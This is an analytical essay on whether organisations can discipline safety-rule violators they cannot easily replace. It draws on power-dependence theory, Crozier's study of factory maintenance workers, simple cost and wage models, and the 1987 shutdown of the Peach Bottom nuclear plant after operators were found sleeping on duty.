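# Key-person dependence and discipline in safety-critical organisations

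## The argument that indispensable people cannot be disciplined

An organisation has key-person dependence when losing one person, or a few, would stop or badly impair its work before it could replace them. Managers mostly treat this as a continuity risk, since the person may fall ill, retire or leave for a competitor. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Dependence Upon Individuals*, an IT standard in that US state, gives the usual remedies of documentation, shared knowledge, succession planning and backup staff. In safety-critical work, such as running a reactor, flying, surgery or air traffic control, the dependence may also weaken discipline. An organisation that cannot run without certain people may be unable to punish or remove them when they break safety rules. It then lacks disciplinary power, the practical ability to correct, penalise, suspend or remove someone for their conduct,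 though it may keep every formal right to do so.

A hypothetical plant has exactly five certified people, which is its minimum staffing, the number of qualified people the rules require for it to run. It has no reserve, meaning extra qualified people who could fill a post at once, and training a sixth person takes fourteen months. The shift manager finds that one of the five has been disabling alarms. She speaks to him informally and he apologises, but three weeks later the alarms are off again. She can give him a formal warning, but that means threatening a harsher penalty, and they both know that anything much harsher would shut the plant for over a year.

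### The ladder of sanctions

*Discipline and grievances at work*, by the British employment-advice body Acas, sets out the employer's steps: informal action wherever possible, then a first written warning, a final written warning, and dismissal or some other sanction.

The regulator can also discipline reactor operators. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, in the eCFR (the online text of the US federal rules), requires anyone who works a reactor's controls, or directs those who do, to be a licensed operator, with a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence for a wilful violation, or for any conduct it judges a hazard to safe operation. The 2025 text of the NRC's Enforcement Policy describes the steps: a notice of violation, an order against the licence, and a ban from all NRC-licensed work, normally for no more than five years but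 permanent in some significant cases. The NRC does not normally fine individuals. A revision in effect since 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026) changed some of the guidance on individuals, so these details may now differ. In medicine and some other professions, a professional body can also remove a person from the register.

| Step | Who decides | Effect on the crew of five |
|---|---|---|
| Private word | Line manager | None |
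| First or final written warning | Employer | None |
| Lost bonus or promotion | Employer | None |
| Suspension or transfer | Employer | Four left until he returns |
| Dismissal | Employer | Four left, and his licence ends with the job |
| Notice of violation | Regulator | None |
| Suspension or loss of licence | Regulator | Four left |
| Ban from licensed work | Regulator | Four left, and no other plant can use him |
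| Removal from a register | Professional body, where there is one | The employer loses him, and so does every other |

A plant's dependence on an operator is an obstacle only to disciplinary steps that take the operator off the roster. The plant can issue a final written warning without losing the operator, but much of the warning's force comes from the dismissal that should follow if the misconduct continues.

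Who controls discipline also matters, because the employer needs the operator and the regulator does not. US practice has long left most judgements of conduct to the employer. According to an NRC history, under the 1955 licensing rule the government examined an operator's competence and health and left management to judge whether he was reliable and trustworthy. The NRC still holds companies responsible for their employees' actions and usually cites the company for an employee's violation, but it sometimes acts against the individual. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* records that in January 2025 the agency sent a notice of violation to a licensed operator at the Oconee plant for breaching the terms of his licence.

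### Where the dependence comes from

A legal licence is the most visible source of indispensability. In July 1983 the NRC published a rule requiring every nuclear power unit to keep a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at all times. Under eCFR Part 55, a licence is non-transferable and covers only the facility for which the NRC issued it, so a plant that is one operator short cannot borrow one from a neighbour. The operator's licence also expires when his employment ends, which leaves him with a poor outside option (what a person can get elsewhere, and how soon, if the present job ends). The required number of operators can vary, because eCFR rules for some newer plant designs have the applicant propose its own numbers and qualifications in a staffing plan.

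Knowledge that nobody else holds is harder to count. Programmers try to measure it with the bus factor or truck factor, which is roughly the number of people a project could lose before it stalled. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) put the number at two or fewer for 87 open-source systems, 65% of its sample. When the researchers checked with developers, 84% of those who gave usable answers agreed at least partly that the people named were the main authors, but only 53% agreed at least partly with the estimated truck factor. Developers may therefore know who wrote most of the code and still doubt how many departures would stall the project.

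Some of this dependence is real, however. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) cites a study of 1,932 open-source projects, of which 16% had lost all their key engineers. Other engineers continued only 41% of those projects. A company that pays its staff would probably be better at finding successors than volunteers are. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) recommends moving people regularly between projects, though each move reduces productivity somewhat. It quotes an old maxim as the extreme case: "If a programmer is indispensable, get rid of him as quickly as possible".

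An organisation may also depend on someone for reputation or revenue. A hospital can still perform operations without its most famous surgeon, and a laboratory can keep running without the scientist whose name attracts funders, but people there fear that patients or money will follow the person who leaves. That loss is a forecast, often made by people with a stake in the answer. These cases therefore especially warrant suspicion of perceived indispensability, the belief that nobody can replace someone, whether or not it is true.

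### Errors and violations

The argument concerns people who knowingly break rules. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. Pressing the wrong button is an error, and so is doing the wrong thing while believing it is right. HSE warns that when poor training causes the second kind of error, people often mistake it for a violation.

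Deliberate violations are not necessarily malicious. According to HSE, most violations come from a wish to get the job done efficiently, often where equipment is badly designed or maintained. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, likewise explains most non-compliance as a rational response to working arrangements. Its categories include situational non-compliance, where strictly following the rules makes the job impossible to finish, and rule-breaking for the employer's real or supposed benefit. *Managing human reliability*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, adds the reckless violation, in which someone breaks a rule despite known dangers to themselves and others. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, does not count sabotage as human error and recommends disciplinary measures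 for it after an investigation.

Whether the man in the invented plant is reckless depends a good deal on the alarm. If a faulty sensor sets it off forty times a night, he is responding badly to a maintenance problem. If the alarm works, and he knows what it is for but silences it because he likes a quiet shift, he is reckless. The argument about indispensable people is most persuasive in the reckless case, but many real violations are not reckless.

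### Three problems that look the same from outside

The fact that a rule-breaker keeps his job does not prove key-person dependence. One rough test is to imagine that the plant had another certified person ready to start immediately. If managers would then remove the rule-breaker, dependence probably protected him.

Legal job protection does not depend on how hard an employee is to replace. In Britain, the Acas (2015) code of practice sets the minimum procedure that an employer should follow in a disciplinary case. An employer who ignores the code and loses at a tribunal may have to pay up to 25% more, according to the government's guidance, *Taking disciplinary action against an employee*. *Disciplinary, dismissal and grievance procedures*, a factsheet from the accountancy body ACCA, warns that a dismissal without a fair process is likely to be unfair however good the reason. These rules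 slow down the dismissal of a cleaner as much as that of a reactor operator, and an employer can still dismiss either after following the procedure.

Favouritism would also survive, because a manager who protects an old friend will still protect him when there are ten spare operators. A manager who does not know about the alarms will do nothing about them, however many operators are on the roster. It can be hard to establish afterwards whether a manager knew. Operators slept on duty at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the NRC's chairman said that managers had either been unaware of conditions or condoned them. NRC staff said that shift supervision and operations management knew.

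The test cannot fully separate these causes. A manager who could not act on bad news has little reason to look for it, so dependence may produce some of the ignorance.

### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The work requires these people.
2. Replacing them takes a long time.
3. The organisation will not stop or slow the work in the meantime.
4. Both sides know this.
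5. So the threat of removal is not credible.
6. So the violations persist.

A threat is credible when the other side expects it to be carried out because doing so would serve whoever made it. Dismissing the man who disables alarms would lose the plant fourteen months of output, while keeping him carries some risk of an accident. As long as managers consider that risk the smaller loss, he has no reason to expect dismissal, even if nobody involved bears any ill will.

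Staffing records can show whether the work requires the people said to be indispensable. British nuclear sites keep a nuclear baseline, the regulator's term for a demonstration that their structure, staffing and competencies are sufficient to manage safety (ONR, *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline*). The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, includes steps for finding and mitigating vulnerabilities in the baseline. The claim that someone is indispensable would be much weaker if the records listed another person qualified to do the work, or if the plant had run lawfully while that person was away with a long illness.

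Replacement time can also be checked, and may be shorter than people on the shift suppose. Under eCFR Part 55, an operator at a power reactor keeps active status by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Someone who has fallen below that can return after 40 hours of supervised shift work if his qualifications are current. A plant with a few such people in its training department can therefore have a replacement in about a week. A plant that must start with a new recruit has to put him through a training programme, a written examination and an operating test, and a candidate who fails must wait two months to reapply.

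When managers say they cannot stop work to remove someone, the best evidence is whether they have stopped it before for other reasons. A plant that has shut down over a leaking valve, at a similar cost, has shown that it can bear the loss, and its managers would need to explain why an operator who disables alarms is less serious. Planned outages are also evidence, because a manager can schedule the removal during one.

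The hardest part to document is what both sides know. Letters, hearing transcripts and testimony might show that an operator feared for his job, which would undercut the argument even in a plant with no reserve operators. But if everyone wrongly believes that the plant cannot replace him, the threat of dismissal fails as it would if the belief were true. Disproving the dependence therefore does not always disprove the conclusion, though it makes the problem much easier to fix, because someone only has to check the roster and tell both sides that he can be replaced.

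The inference that the threat of discipline is hollow has two weak points. First, the regulator does not lose the plant's revenue when it pulls a licence, though it is unclear how much an operator should fear this. *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) counts 71 NRC escalated enforcement actions in 2025, down from 73 the year before, against companies and individuals combined. Second, the plant cannot dismiss him today, but it can start training his successor and tell him so. He then knows that his protection will end in fourteen months. If a manager never starts the training, unwillingness is at least as much of a problem as dependence.

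Even if an organisation cannot credibly threaten to remove people, violations do not necessarily persist. Lost bonuses, closer supervision and fines all keep the five people on the roster. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported the first fines the NRC had set for individual operators, at $500 to $1,000 each. These fines were small, but a fine does not require anyone to leave the control room. The NRC has also considered intermediate penalties. ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported that it was asking for views on bans shorter than a year, because a longer ban could badly damage a person's livelihood. A comparison within one organisation would be the most telling evidence. If people it could replace in a week disable alarms as often as people it could not replace in a year, dependence is not what keeps the violations going.

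### The premise left unstated

Even if all six steps are true, the dependence might do little harm to safety. The argument matters because people who make it also assume that removing violators makes the work safer. This is plausible for the reckless operator with a working alarm, but probably false for the operator with the faulty sensor, because his replacement will hear the same alarm forty times a night and will eventually use the same switch. HSE treats a violation's root cause as central to preventing it, and its ways of managing violations include designing them out and involving the workforce in drawing up rules. Similarly, the NRC typically takes no action against an employee when poor training or inadequate procedures are to blame.

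Removal also deprives the crew of experience and means longer hours for the remaining four if the plant finds a way to keep running. Colleagues who have watched a dismissal may stop reporting their own slips. "Just culture" policies address this worry by protecting honest reports and reserving sanctions for reckless or deliberate conduct. If a plant removed its violators and other staff then committed the same violations, that would be evidence against the unstated premise.

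## Why people who are hard to replace gain power over their managers

In the early 1960s, several sociologists tried to explain why subordinates sometimes get their way with their managers, by asking what each side needs from the other. Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person, so calling someone powerful means little unless you say over whom. The man who disables alarms in the five-person plant has no power over his bank, and he would have much less over his shift manager if she had a sixth operator.

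### Power as the other side's dependence

The plant's dependence on the operator rises with how much it wants what he helps to produce, and falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson counted the cost of the alternative too, so a replacement who needs fourteen months of training reduces the dependence only slightly. He left the exact formula to be settled by experiment, but he did set one side's power equal to the other side's dependence:

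Pab = Dba

Here Pab is the power of A over B, and Dba is the dependence of B on A. Power is the amount of resistance A could overcome, whether or not he tries. An operator may therefore have power over his manager for years without anyone noticing, because it shows only when he wants something she would rather refuse, such as a night shift without alarms.

The operator also depends on the plant for his wage and his licence, which gives the plant power over him. If both sides depend heavily on each other, their power is balanced, but each can still do the other a lot of harm. The reactor operator therefore has much less of an advantage than a programmer whose employer cannot replace him and whom three competitors would hire tomorrow.

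Emerson listed four ways in which the weaker side can restore the balance. Applied to the plant, they are:

- wanting less from the relationship, for example by accepting lower output;
- finding another source, for example by training a successor;
- giving the operator more reasons to value the job, such as money or status;
- cutting off his alternatives, as a ban from all NRC-licensed work would do.

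In Emerson's numerical example, a group of five depends on its most valued member at a level of 5, while he depends on the group at a level of only 1. He can leave more easily than anyone else, so the group gives him recognition until his dependence also reaches 5. By this reasoning, organisations will tend to honour the people who are hardest to replace. These honours might make discipline easier, since a chief operator can lose his title and stay on the roster, but they might also make it embarrassing to admit that he has been switching off alarms.

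A worse possibility is what Emerson called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less, but the imbalance does not change. A shift manager who cannot stop someone silencing an alarm may gradually persuade herself that the alarm never mattered much. She would then stop mentioning it to her superiors, who would not know that she had given way.

Emerson's paper is mostly theory, illustrated with examples from children's friendships and courtship. It also reports two experiments, in which people conformed more to a group if they cared about it, and less if other groups accepted them. These results broadly support the argument, though conforming to a group is very different from obeying an alarm procedure.

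The American sociologist David Mechanic argued in 1962 that secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates have more power than their rank suggests because they control access to people, information and "instrumentalities", roughly the means of getting work done. Replaceability is only one of the factors he lists, along with length of service, a central position, skill, effort and willingness to use power. Two operators may be equally hard to replace, but only one of them may ever exploit it. Inmates can have power without being hard to replace, because a prison cannot dismiss them however little it needs them.

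### The maintenance workers in Crozier's factories

The classic case is a French state monopoly. Michel Crozier studied three of its factories in *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of a book first published in French in 1963. He withheld the monopoly's name, but later writers usually identify it as the tobacco monopoly.

Each workshop had a foreman, 60 to 130 production workers and about a dozen maintenance workers. A maintenance worker usually had sole charge of three machines, and he answered to the factory's technical engineer, so the foreman could not give him orders. Detailed rules governed nearly everything, including how seniority decided who got which post and how to reassign people after a machine stopped. But no rule could determine when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines.

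If a machine stoppage lasted more than an hour and a half, production workers had to make up the lost output. A longer one could move them to unpopular work at lower pay, or cause posts to be reassigned by seniority. The foreman could not help, because he could not repair the machine or judge whether the maintenance worker was taking too long. According to Crozier, foremen who quarrelled with maintenance workers always lost.

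The foremen seem to have known this. When Crozier asked whether the maintenance workers undermined their authority, 17% said yes and more than a third refused to answer. Fewer than half of the foremen said they would join the monopoly again, compared with about three-quarters of the workers. The more contented foremen tended to say that there were no discipline problems. Crozier interpreted their contentment as resignation, which looks very much like cost reduction.

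Crozier also asked the production workers whether the mechanics repaired machines as quickly as they could. A third said yes, 55% said it depended on the mechanic, and 12% said no. In two of the factories, he could compare the machine operators, who dealt with the mechanics directly, with colleagues who did not. Only 5% of the operators said no, compared with 25% of the others.

Crozier thought the operators needed the mechanics' goodwill too much to criticise them. They may instead have seen the repairs up close and known how hard they were, but Crozier's explanation fits better with his finding that the operators complained more than their colleagues about the technical service in general. That comparison covers only 58 people, so it is weak evidence on its own. If he was right, though, a lack of complaints about an indispensable person is poor evidence that he behaves well.

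The case is seriously limited as evidence about discipline because the factory director could not hire or dismiss workers, or even choose his subordinates. He could not have sacked a slow mechanic even if replacements had been available. The study shows that people who control a scarce skill gain influence over those around them, but it does not show that scarcity kept the mechanics in their jobs. In addition, the misconduct was slow repair work, and nobody accused the mechanics of breaking safety rules.

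A good part of the workshop's dependence on the mechanics came from how it organised their work, rather than from the machines themselves. Crozier noted that other factories, in France and abroad, had comparable stoppages and handled them much better. In this workshop, the mechanics' monopoly gave each of them his own machines and left nobody else able to check his work. People who benefit from such an arrangement also have reasons to preserve it. Crozier described a strong tendency for people to make themselves indispensable by keeping their methods secret and their expertise inaccessible to others. For example, an operator who never writes down how he deals with an unreliable pump makes it take longer to replace him.

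In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, an English version of one chapter, Crozier wrote that "the more narrowly the organization is regulated, the greater the independence of the experts". When rules cover almost everything, everyone else depends on the few people whose work the rules cannot cover. Frustrated colleagues then demand more rules to curb the experts' privileges, which further strengthens the experts whom the new rules miss.

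In 1971 the organisation theorist David Hickson and four colleagues generalised this kind of finding to whole departments. In their theory, a department gains power by coping with uncertainty that affects other departments, by being central to their work, and by being hard to substitute. A maintenance department that faced breakdowns but could not fix the machines would get blame instead of influence. The French mechanics met all three conditions, which suggests three ways to reduce their power. The monopoly could have prevented more breakdowns, kept spare machines so that each breakdown stopped less work, or made the mechanics easier to replace by teaching the production workers to do simple repairs.

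### What the third dismissal costs

These theories explain why dependence gives people power, but not how much misconduct an employer will tolerate. To illustrate, suppose a plant needs 24 operators to run one unit and has 26. Training a new operator takes eighteen months, or about 547 days, and a closed unit costs $1 million a day. Covering for each missing operator over those eighteen months costs $1 million in overtime.

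| Dismissal | Operators left | Extra cost of this dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | About $1 million |
| Second | 24 | About $1 million |
| Third | 23 | Up to about $547 million |
| Fourth | 22 | Very little, if the plant can train several people at once |

The third figure is a maximum. If a former shift worker in the training department can requalify in a week, the closure costs $7 million. The two spare operators also have to cover illness and resignations, so a cautious manager may feel she can dismiss only one person.

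If there is also a risk of an accident that would cost $10 billion, dismissing one of the first two people is worthwhile when keeping him would raise that risk by more than 0.01 percentage points over the eighteen months. For the third person, the threshold is nearly 5.5 percentage points.

Suppose the manager believes that each operator who disables alarms adds one percentage point to the risk of an accident, an expected loss of $100 million. She would readily dismiss the first two operators and keep the third, although he did the same thing. Given her numbers, she is not being weak or corrupt. But her numbers may be wrong, and she has a motive to underestimate the accident risk, because a low estimate spares her a very unpleasant decision.

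The calculation also counts only the plant's own money. An accident could harm people who live nearby, and if the company would not pay for all of that harm, its managers have too little reason to dismiss the third operator.

### When several people break the same rule

Discipline that works on one person can fail on a group. A plant that has 26 operators and needs 24 to stay open can dismiss one for disabling alarms and still have a spare. If ten operators disable alarms, the plant can still dismiss at most two. If it picks those two at random, each of the ten has a 20% chance of losing his job. If all 26 take part, the chance falls to about 8%.

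The problem may be worse than that, because dismissing two people out of ten for the same offence looks unfair. Colleagues and unions will ask why these two were chosen, and a tribunal may too. If the manager decides she must treat all ten alike, she has to dismiss everyone or no one. Dismissal is then almost certain when only one or two operators break the rule, but very unlikely once a third joins them.

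The same plant, with the same staff and rules, can therefore settle into two different states. An operator who expects everyone else to leave the alarms on knows that he would be the only offender, so he leaves them on too. If he expects everyone else to switch them off, he has little to fear from doing the same. A plant's alarms could stay on for years without its managers realising that this depended on what the operators expected of one another. This is a practical concern, since more than one operator slept on duty at Peach Bottom.

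But the group is not always safe from dismissal. Once the unit has closed, each further dismissal costs very little. With the numbers above and the all-or-nothing rule, the expected accident loss is $300 million for three violators, which is less than the cost of closing, and $600 million for six, which is more. Three to five people could therefore break the rule without being dismissed, but six could not. This result depends on the risks adding up and on the plant being able to train six people at once. I would not expect any real group to know its own limit.

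A manager could also use a small reserve of spare operators to deter more people by announcing the order in which she would dismiss offenders. Suppose she publishes a list of all 26 operators and promises to dismiss the first two on it who disable an alarm. The top two face certain dismissal if they disable one, so they comply. Both dismissals are then still available for the next two, so they comply as well. The same reasoning applies to everyone below them, so two spare operators are enough to deter all 26.

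This works only if the manager can tell who switched off the alarm and everyone believes she will keep her promise. It also fails if two people are reckless enough to break the rule anyway. Once she has dismissed them, she has no spare operators for eighteen months, and the other 24 know it.

A group can also take away the support a manager needs from other staff. Emerson gave the example of a dean who can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty agree that he should. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, they would take the professor's side. A shift manager who disciplines one man for disabling alarms can probably count on his colleagues' support. If ten men disable alarms, many of the colleagues whose support she needs are the people she is trying to discipline.

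Private doubts within the group may not help a manager. Crozier discussed his survey with seven maintenance workers, most of whom had been lukewarm about their trade in earlier individual interviews. Together they gave their group's official, enthusiastic view, even after he showed them the results. Operators who privately dislike what their colleagues are doing might similarly say nothing when a manager asks.

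Staff can even retaliate by following the rules. Crozier described the *grève du zèle*, in which French public employees followed every rule to the letter until work slowed to a crawl. He also cited the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who found that supervisors and workers both used punitive rules as bargaining tools, because either side could insist on a rule or let it lapse. A manager who ignores the disabled alarms may be getting something in return, such as staff's willingness to work overtime at short notice. If so, a spare operator would not be enough to change her mind, because she would still need the others' goodwill.

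### What dismissal costs the employee

Even an employer who can afford to dismiss someone will not frighten him much if he can find an equally good job next week. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz built a model of this in 1984, as part of an explanation of unemployment. An employee complies if

w ≥ w0 + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

where, with money in thousands of dollars a year and all rates per year:

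- w is the wage;
- w0 is his income while out of work;
- e is the burden of complying, such as staying awake or putting up with the alarm, expressed in money;
- q is the rate at which the employer catches and dismisses people who do not comply;
- a is the rate at which someone out of work finds a new job;
- b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons;
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less he values money later than money now.

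Let V be how much more having the job is worth to a worker, over his whole future, than being out of work. Breaking the rule saves him e a year, but he risks losing V at a rate of q a year, so his expected loss is qV a year. He complies if qV is at least e, so V must be at least e/q.

The second step is to work out V. Each year, a compliant employee is better off than someone out of work by w − e − w0. This advantage ends if he loses the job anyway (at rate b) or the other person finds one (at rate a), and he discounts the future at rate r, so V = (w − e − w0)/(a + b + r). V must be at least e/q, and rearranging gives the condition above.

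Suppose w0 = 0, e = 10, q = 0.5, b = 0.1 and r = 0.05. If a worker would need two years on average to find another job after being dismissed, a is 0.5 and the wage needed to keep him honest is 23. If he would need a month, a is 12 and the wage is 253, eleven times as high, although his work is no harder and the employer watches him just as closely.

In the model, the employer can easily replace anyone it dismisses. Key-person dependence can be included by lowering q, the chance that a violator is caught and dismissed. If managers become ten times less likely to dismiss a violator because they need him, q falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

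| Necessary wage | New job after two years on average | New job after a month on average |
|---|---|---|
| Employer dismisses readily (q = 0.5) | 23 | 253 |
| Employer rarely dismisses (q = 0.05) | 140 | 2,440 |

The two kinds of dependence multiply each other's effect. To deter misconduct, an employer who badly needs someone with excellent alternatives would have to pay him about a hundred times as much as someone who is easy to replace and has poor alternatives. If the employer would never dismiss him, no wage is high enough. Better surveillance does not solve this. A perfect log of every disabled alarm raises the chance of catching him, but his chance of being dismissed stays at zero if the employer never acts on the log.

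A reactor operator probably has a low value of a because of his licence and belongs on the left of the table, where a modest increase in the employer's willingness to dismiss has a large effect. The programmer with three offers belongs on the right. A pay rise might keep him from leaving, but it is an expensive way to make him follow rules.

### What the models leave out

The wage condition treats following a safety rule as a pure burden, but for many people it isn't. An operator who takes pride in his work may leave the alarm on because he thinks competent operators do, and because he will be on the site if something goes wrong. For him e may be zero, in which case he needs no threat to follow the rule, and the condition requires only that his wage be at least what he would get if he were unemployed.

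The French mechanics are some evidence that fear of dismissal is not the only thing that makes people work properly. About two-thirds told Crozier that they liked their trade very much, and none spoke badly of it. They had little to fear from the foreman or the director, yet only 12% of the production workers in the relevant workshops said flatly that the mechanics failed to do what they should. The most common answer was that it depended on the mechanic. If fear were the only motive, we would expect the answers to be much more uniform and much more negative.

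Professional norms are less reliable when they come from the group itself. Crozier found that pressure from colleagues partly replaced pressure from superiors. In a control room, colleagues might refuse to work with an operator who disables alarms, but they might also mock a newcomer for leaving them on. Fear of accidents can fade too, because someone who has repeatedly silenced an alarm without harm has reason to think that doing so is safe.

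The models also assume that managers know whom they can replace. Emerson asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitchers matter more or because good ones are harder to find. He thought scarcity had the most influence on such judgements over time. Managers may therefore keep treating a role as vital after the shortage has ended, and tolerate misconduct from someone they could replace within a month.

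Managers can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how many operators they can lose. If a manager counts 26 operators but overlooks one lapsed licence, her second dismissal will leave too few licensed operators to keep the unit open.

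## Reactor operators asleep at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the two large reactors at Peach Bottom in the 1980s. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The case fits the argument about indispensable people in several respects, but it is unclear whether managers tolerated the sleeping because licensed operators were in short supply. Managers had put up with misconduct for years, the people responsible held licences that took a long time to earn, and the company later admitted that it had started training replacements too late.

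### How licensing makes operators scarce

Licensed operators are either reactor operators or the senior reactor operators who direct them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) minimum staffing rule took effect in January 1984. Peach Bottom's own operating conditions called for two senior operators and three reactor operators on every shift, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Six rotating crews therefore needed 12 senior operators and 18 reactor operators, without allowing for illness or resignations.

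The company's attempt to train more operators after the shutdown shows how slow the process is. In August 1987 it began an accelerated course for experienced staff already working at the plant in unlicensed jobs. They got their licences in the summer of 1988, but could work only while a reactor was in cold shutdown or refuelling. They needed more training before they could run one at power.

Newcomers took even longer. The company recruited 15 people in the summer of 1987, 14 of them with Navy nuclear experience. In October 1988 they were still finishing qualifying as auxiliary operators, an unlicensed job on the way to a licence. A manager who dismissed a reactor operator in 1985 would therefore have waited at least a year for a successor, unless someone was already in training.

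A licence was also little evidence that its holder would stay awake on duty. Employers were still mostly responsible for judging operators' reliability, so the NRC relied on the company to notice how its operators behaved during night shifts.

### Two years of warnings

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, inspects and rates its members' plants. Its warnings about Peach Bottom are in a packet of letters and evaluations that the company's president sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

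INPO's December 1984 evaluation found that the plant's performance was declining. In January 1985 its team told the chief executive and the president about a "pervasive unwillingness by managers and supervisors to confront" staff or enforce standards. The team also reported that plant managers expected higher authority to overturn or undermine strong action. On 10 June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator on duty who appeared to be asleep, and the NRC held an enforcement conference about it eleven days later.

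INPO came back in December 1985 and put the plant in the lowest of its five categories. It had evaluated 44 plants over the previous year, and only three others had done as badly. Its observers had recorded more than 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their work. At the closing meeting, the company's managers successfully challenged four or five of these, and the discussion dwelt on those few. A week later, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive, Lee Everett, that the company was using its knowledge "to defend the status quo". Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting, but he accepted that the plant's management needed significant improvement.

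A follow-up team visited in April 1986. According to its notes, a shift technical adviser, whose job was to give the crew engineering advice, came up behind the operator of a running reactor and kicked him behind the knee, making his legs buckle. Another time, the adviser threw a pad of paper at an operator. Neither the shift superintendent nor the control room supervisor who saw the horseplay spoke to him about it. A shortage of operators does little to explain why they said nothing, because speaking to him would not have taken anyone off the roster.

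In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the operations staff as complacent about following procedures and proposed a fine for a series of errors by licensed operators. The company had already received three fines for violations that involved personnel errors. The NRC's most senior staff official wrote to the company's chief executive that month, and the NRC's chairman met him privately in November.

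The company responded by drawing up an improvement programme in 1985 and another in 1986, and by reorganising its senior nuclear management at the end of 1986. INPO saw some progress in October 1986 and moved the plant up one category, but it also counted 20 incidents in 22 months that it blamed on inadequate guidance and supervision of operators.

### The engineers' report and the shutdown

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, and put one on each shift to help make the operators more professional. The operators strongly resented them. According to interviews in the company's later investigation, the operators kept one engineer out of the area around the controls. On another occasion a crew threw one of the company's own quality inspectors out of the control room and laughed about it afterwards. INPO thought resentment of the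 engineers had probably made the operators' conduct worse.

The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing. When this did not help, they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose regional office received the information on 24 March 1987. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down a week later. It concluded that every level of plant management had known about the sleeping or should have known, and had done too little about it.

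In May 1987 the company reported allegations that essentially every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the months before the shutdown. Its investigators collected about seven inches of interview records. INPO's staff saw them only after the company had refused one request and Pate had insisted. According to the summary of these records in Austin's packet, someone described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and someone else reported that only one person had been in the room while the reactors were at power. Operators also played video games and had rubber-band fights.

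INPO found that the company had written no analysis of these allegations. When the NRC later interviewed the operators who still held licences, every one admitted to some form of inattentiveness that violated his licence.

The company reported shutdown costs of $58 million for 1987, or about $210,000 a day. That is about a fifth of the daily cost in the earlier invented example, but still a strong reason to keep a plant running. The company did not close the plant over its operators' conduct in the two years after INPO's first warning. The NRC, which lost no revenue by closing the plant, closed it within a week of the engineers' report.

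Getting permission to restart took much longer. The company submitted a recovery plan in August 1987, and the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told its executives in September that their management problems were just as serious as those at the plant. In October the NRC's staff postponed further review, partly because the plan did not address the company's failure to find and fix its own problems. The company submitted a new plan in two parts. In March 1988 its chief executive and president both retired.

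In August 1988 the NRC sent enforcement letters to 36 individuals. It fined all the operators except the newest, including some who had left, partly to deter others. The individual fines were small, the Los Angeles Times reported, while the proposed fine for the company was $1.25 million. The NRC's staff accepted the new plan in October 1988, and the first reactor restarted in the spring of 1989, about two years after the order.

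### Who left and who stayed

The company removed the shift superintendents, the most senior licence holders on each crew, from licensed duties, which ended their licences. It also removed the plant manager and several others at the station from their jobs or otherwise disciplined them. INPO complained in January 1988 that nobody at headquarters had yet been disciplined similarly, and warned that operators would conclude they were scapegoats. After the two retirements in March, the senior vice president for nuclear power moved to a construction project at Limerick, the company's other nuclear station.

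Most of the ordinary operators went through a retraining programme and kept their licences. One resigned, and two others decided to stop doing licensed work.

This pattern fits poorly with the argument about dependence, because the superintendents were presumably harder to replace than the operators under them. The company put a new kind of shift manager in charge of each shift, an engineer with a degree and between 6 and 14 years at the company. By January 1988 all six new crews had passed an NRC assessment on a simulator, though a later round of tests found some deficiencies. The company had replaced the heads of all its shifts in less than a year. But both reactors were shut at the time, so losing a superintendent did not reduce its electricity output. Removing all of them at once in 1985 would have been far more expensive.

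The NRC seriously considered revoking the remaining operators' licences. It waited until they had finished retraining and then interviewed each of them between February and May 1988. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave five reasons for not suspending them:

- they had been through an extensive rehabilitation programme;
- they had been candid, and most had accepted personal responsibility when they could have blamed their managers;
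- their managers bore much of the responsibility for the climate at the plant;
- their technical knowledge and experience were high, so keeping some of them would be in the interest of reactor safety;
- the rehabilitation appeared to have worked.

The point about experience is the clearest sign of dependence in the case, because the other four reasons would apply equally to people the plant could replace in a week. Even so, it concerns the quality of the crews, and the NRC did not claim that the plant needed these particular people to run. A regulator with no interest in selling electricity might well give the same reason, since a control room full of beginners has its own risks.

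INPO evaluated the plant in September 1987, six months after the shutdown, and moved it back down to the lowest category. It suggested that one factor may have been the loss of technical knowledge as key people in operations and management left.

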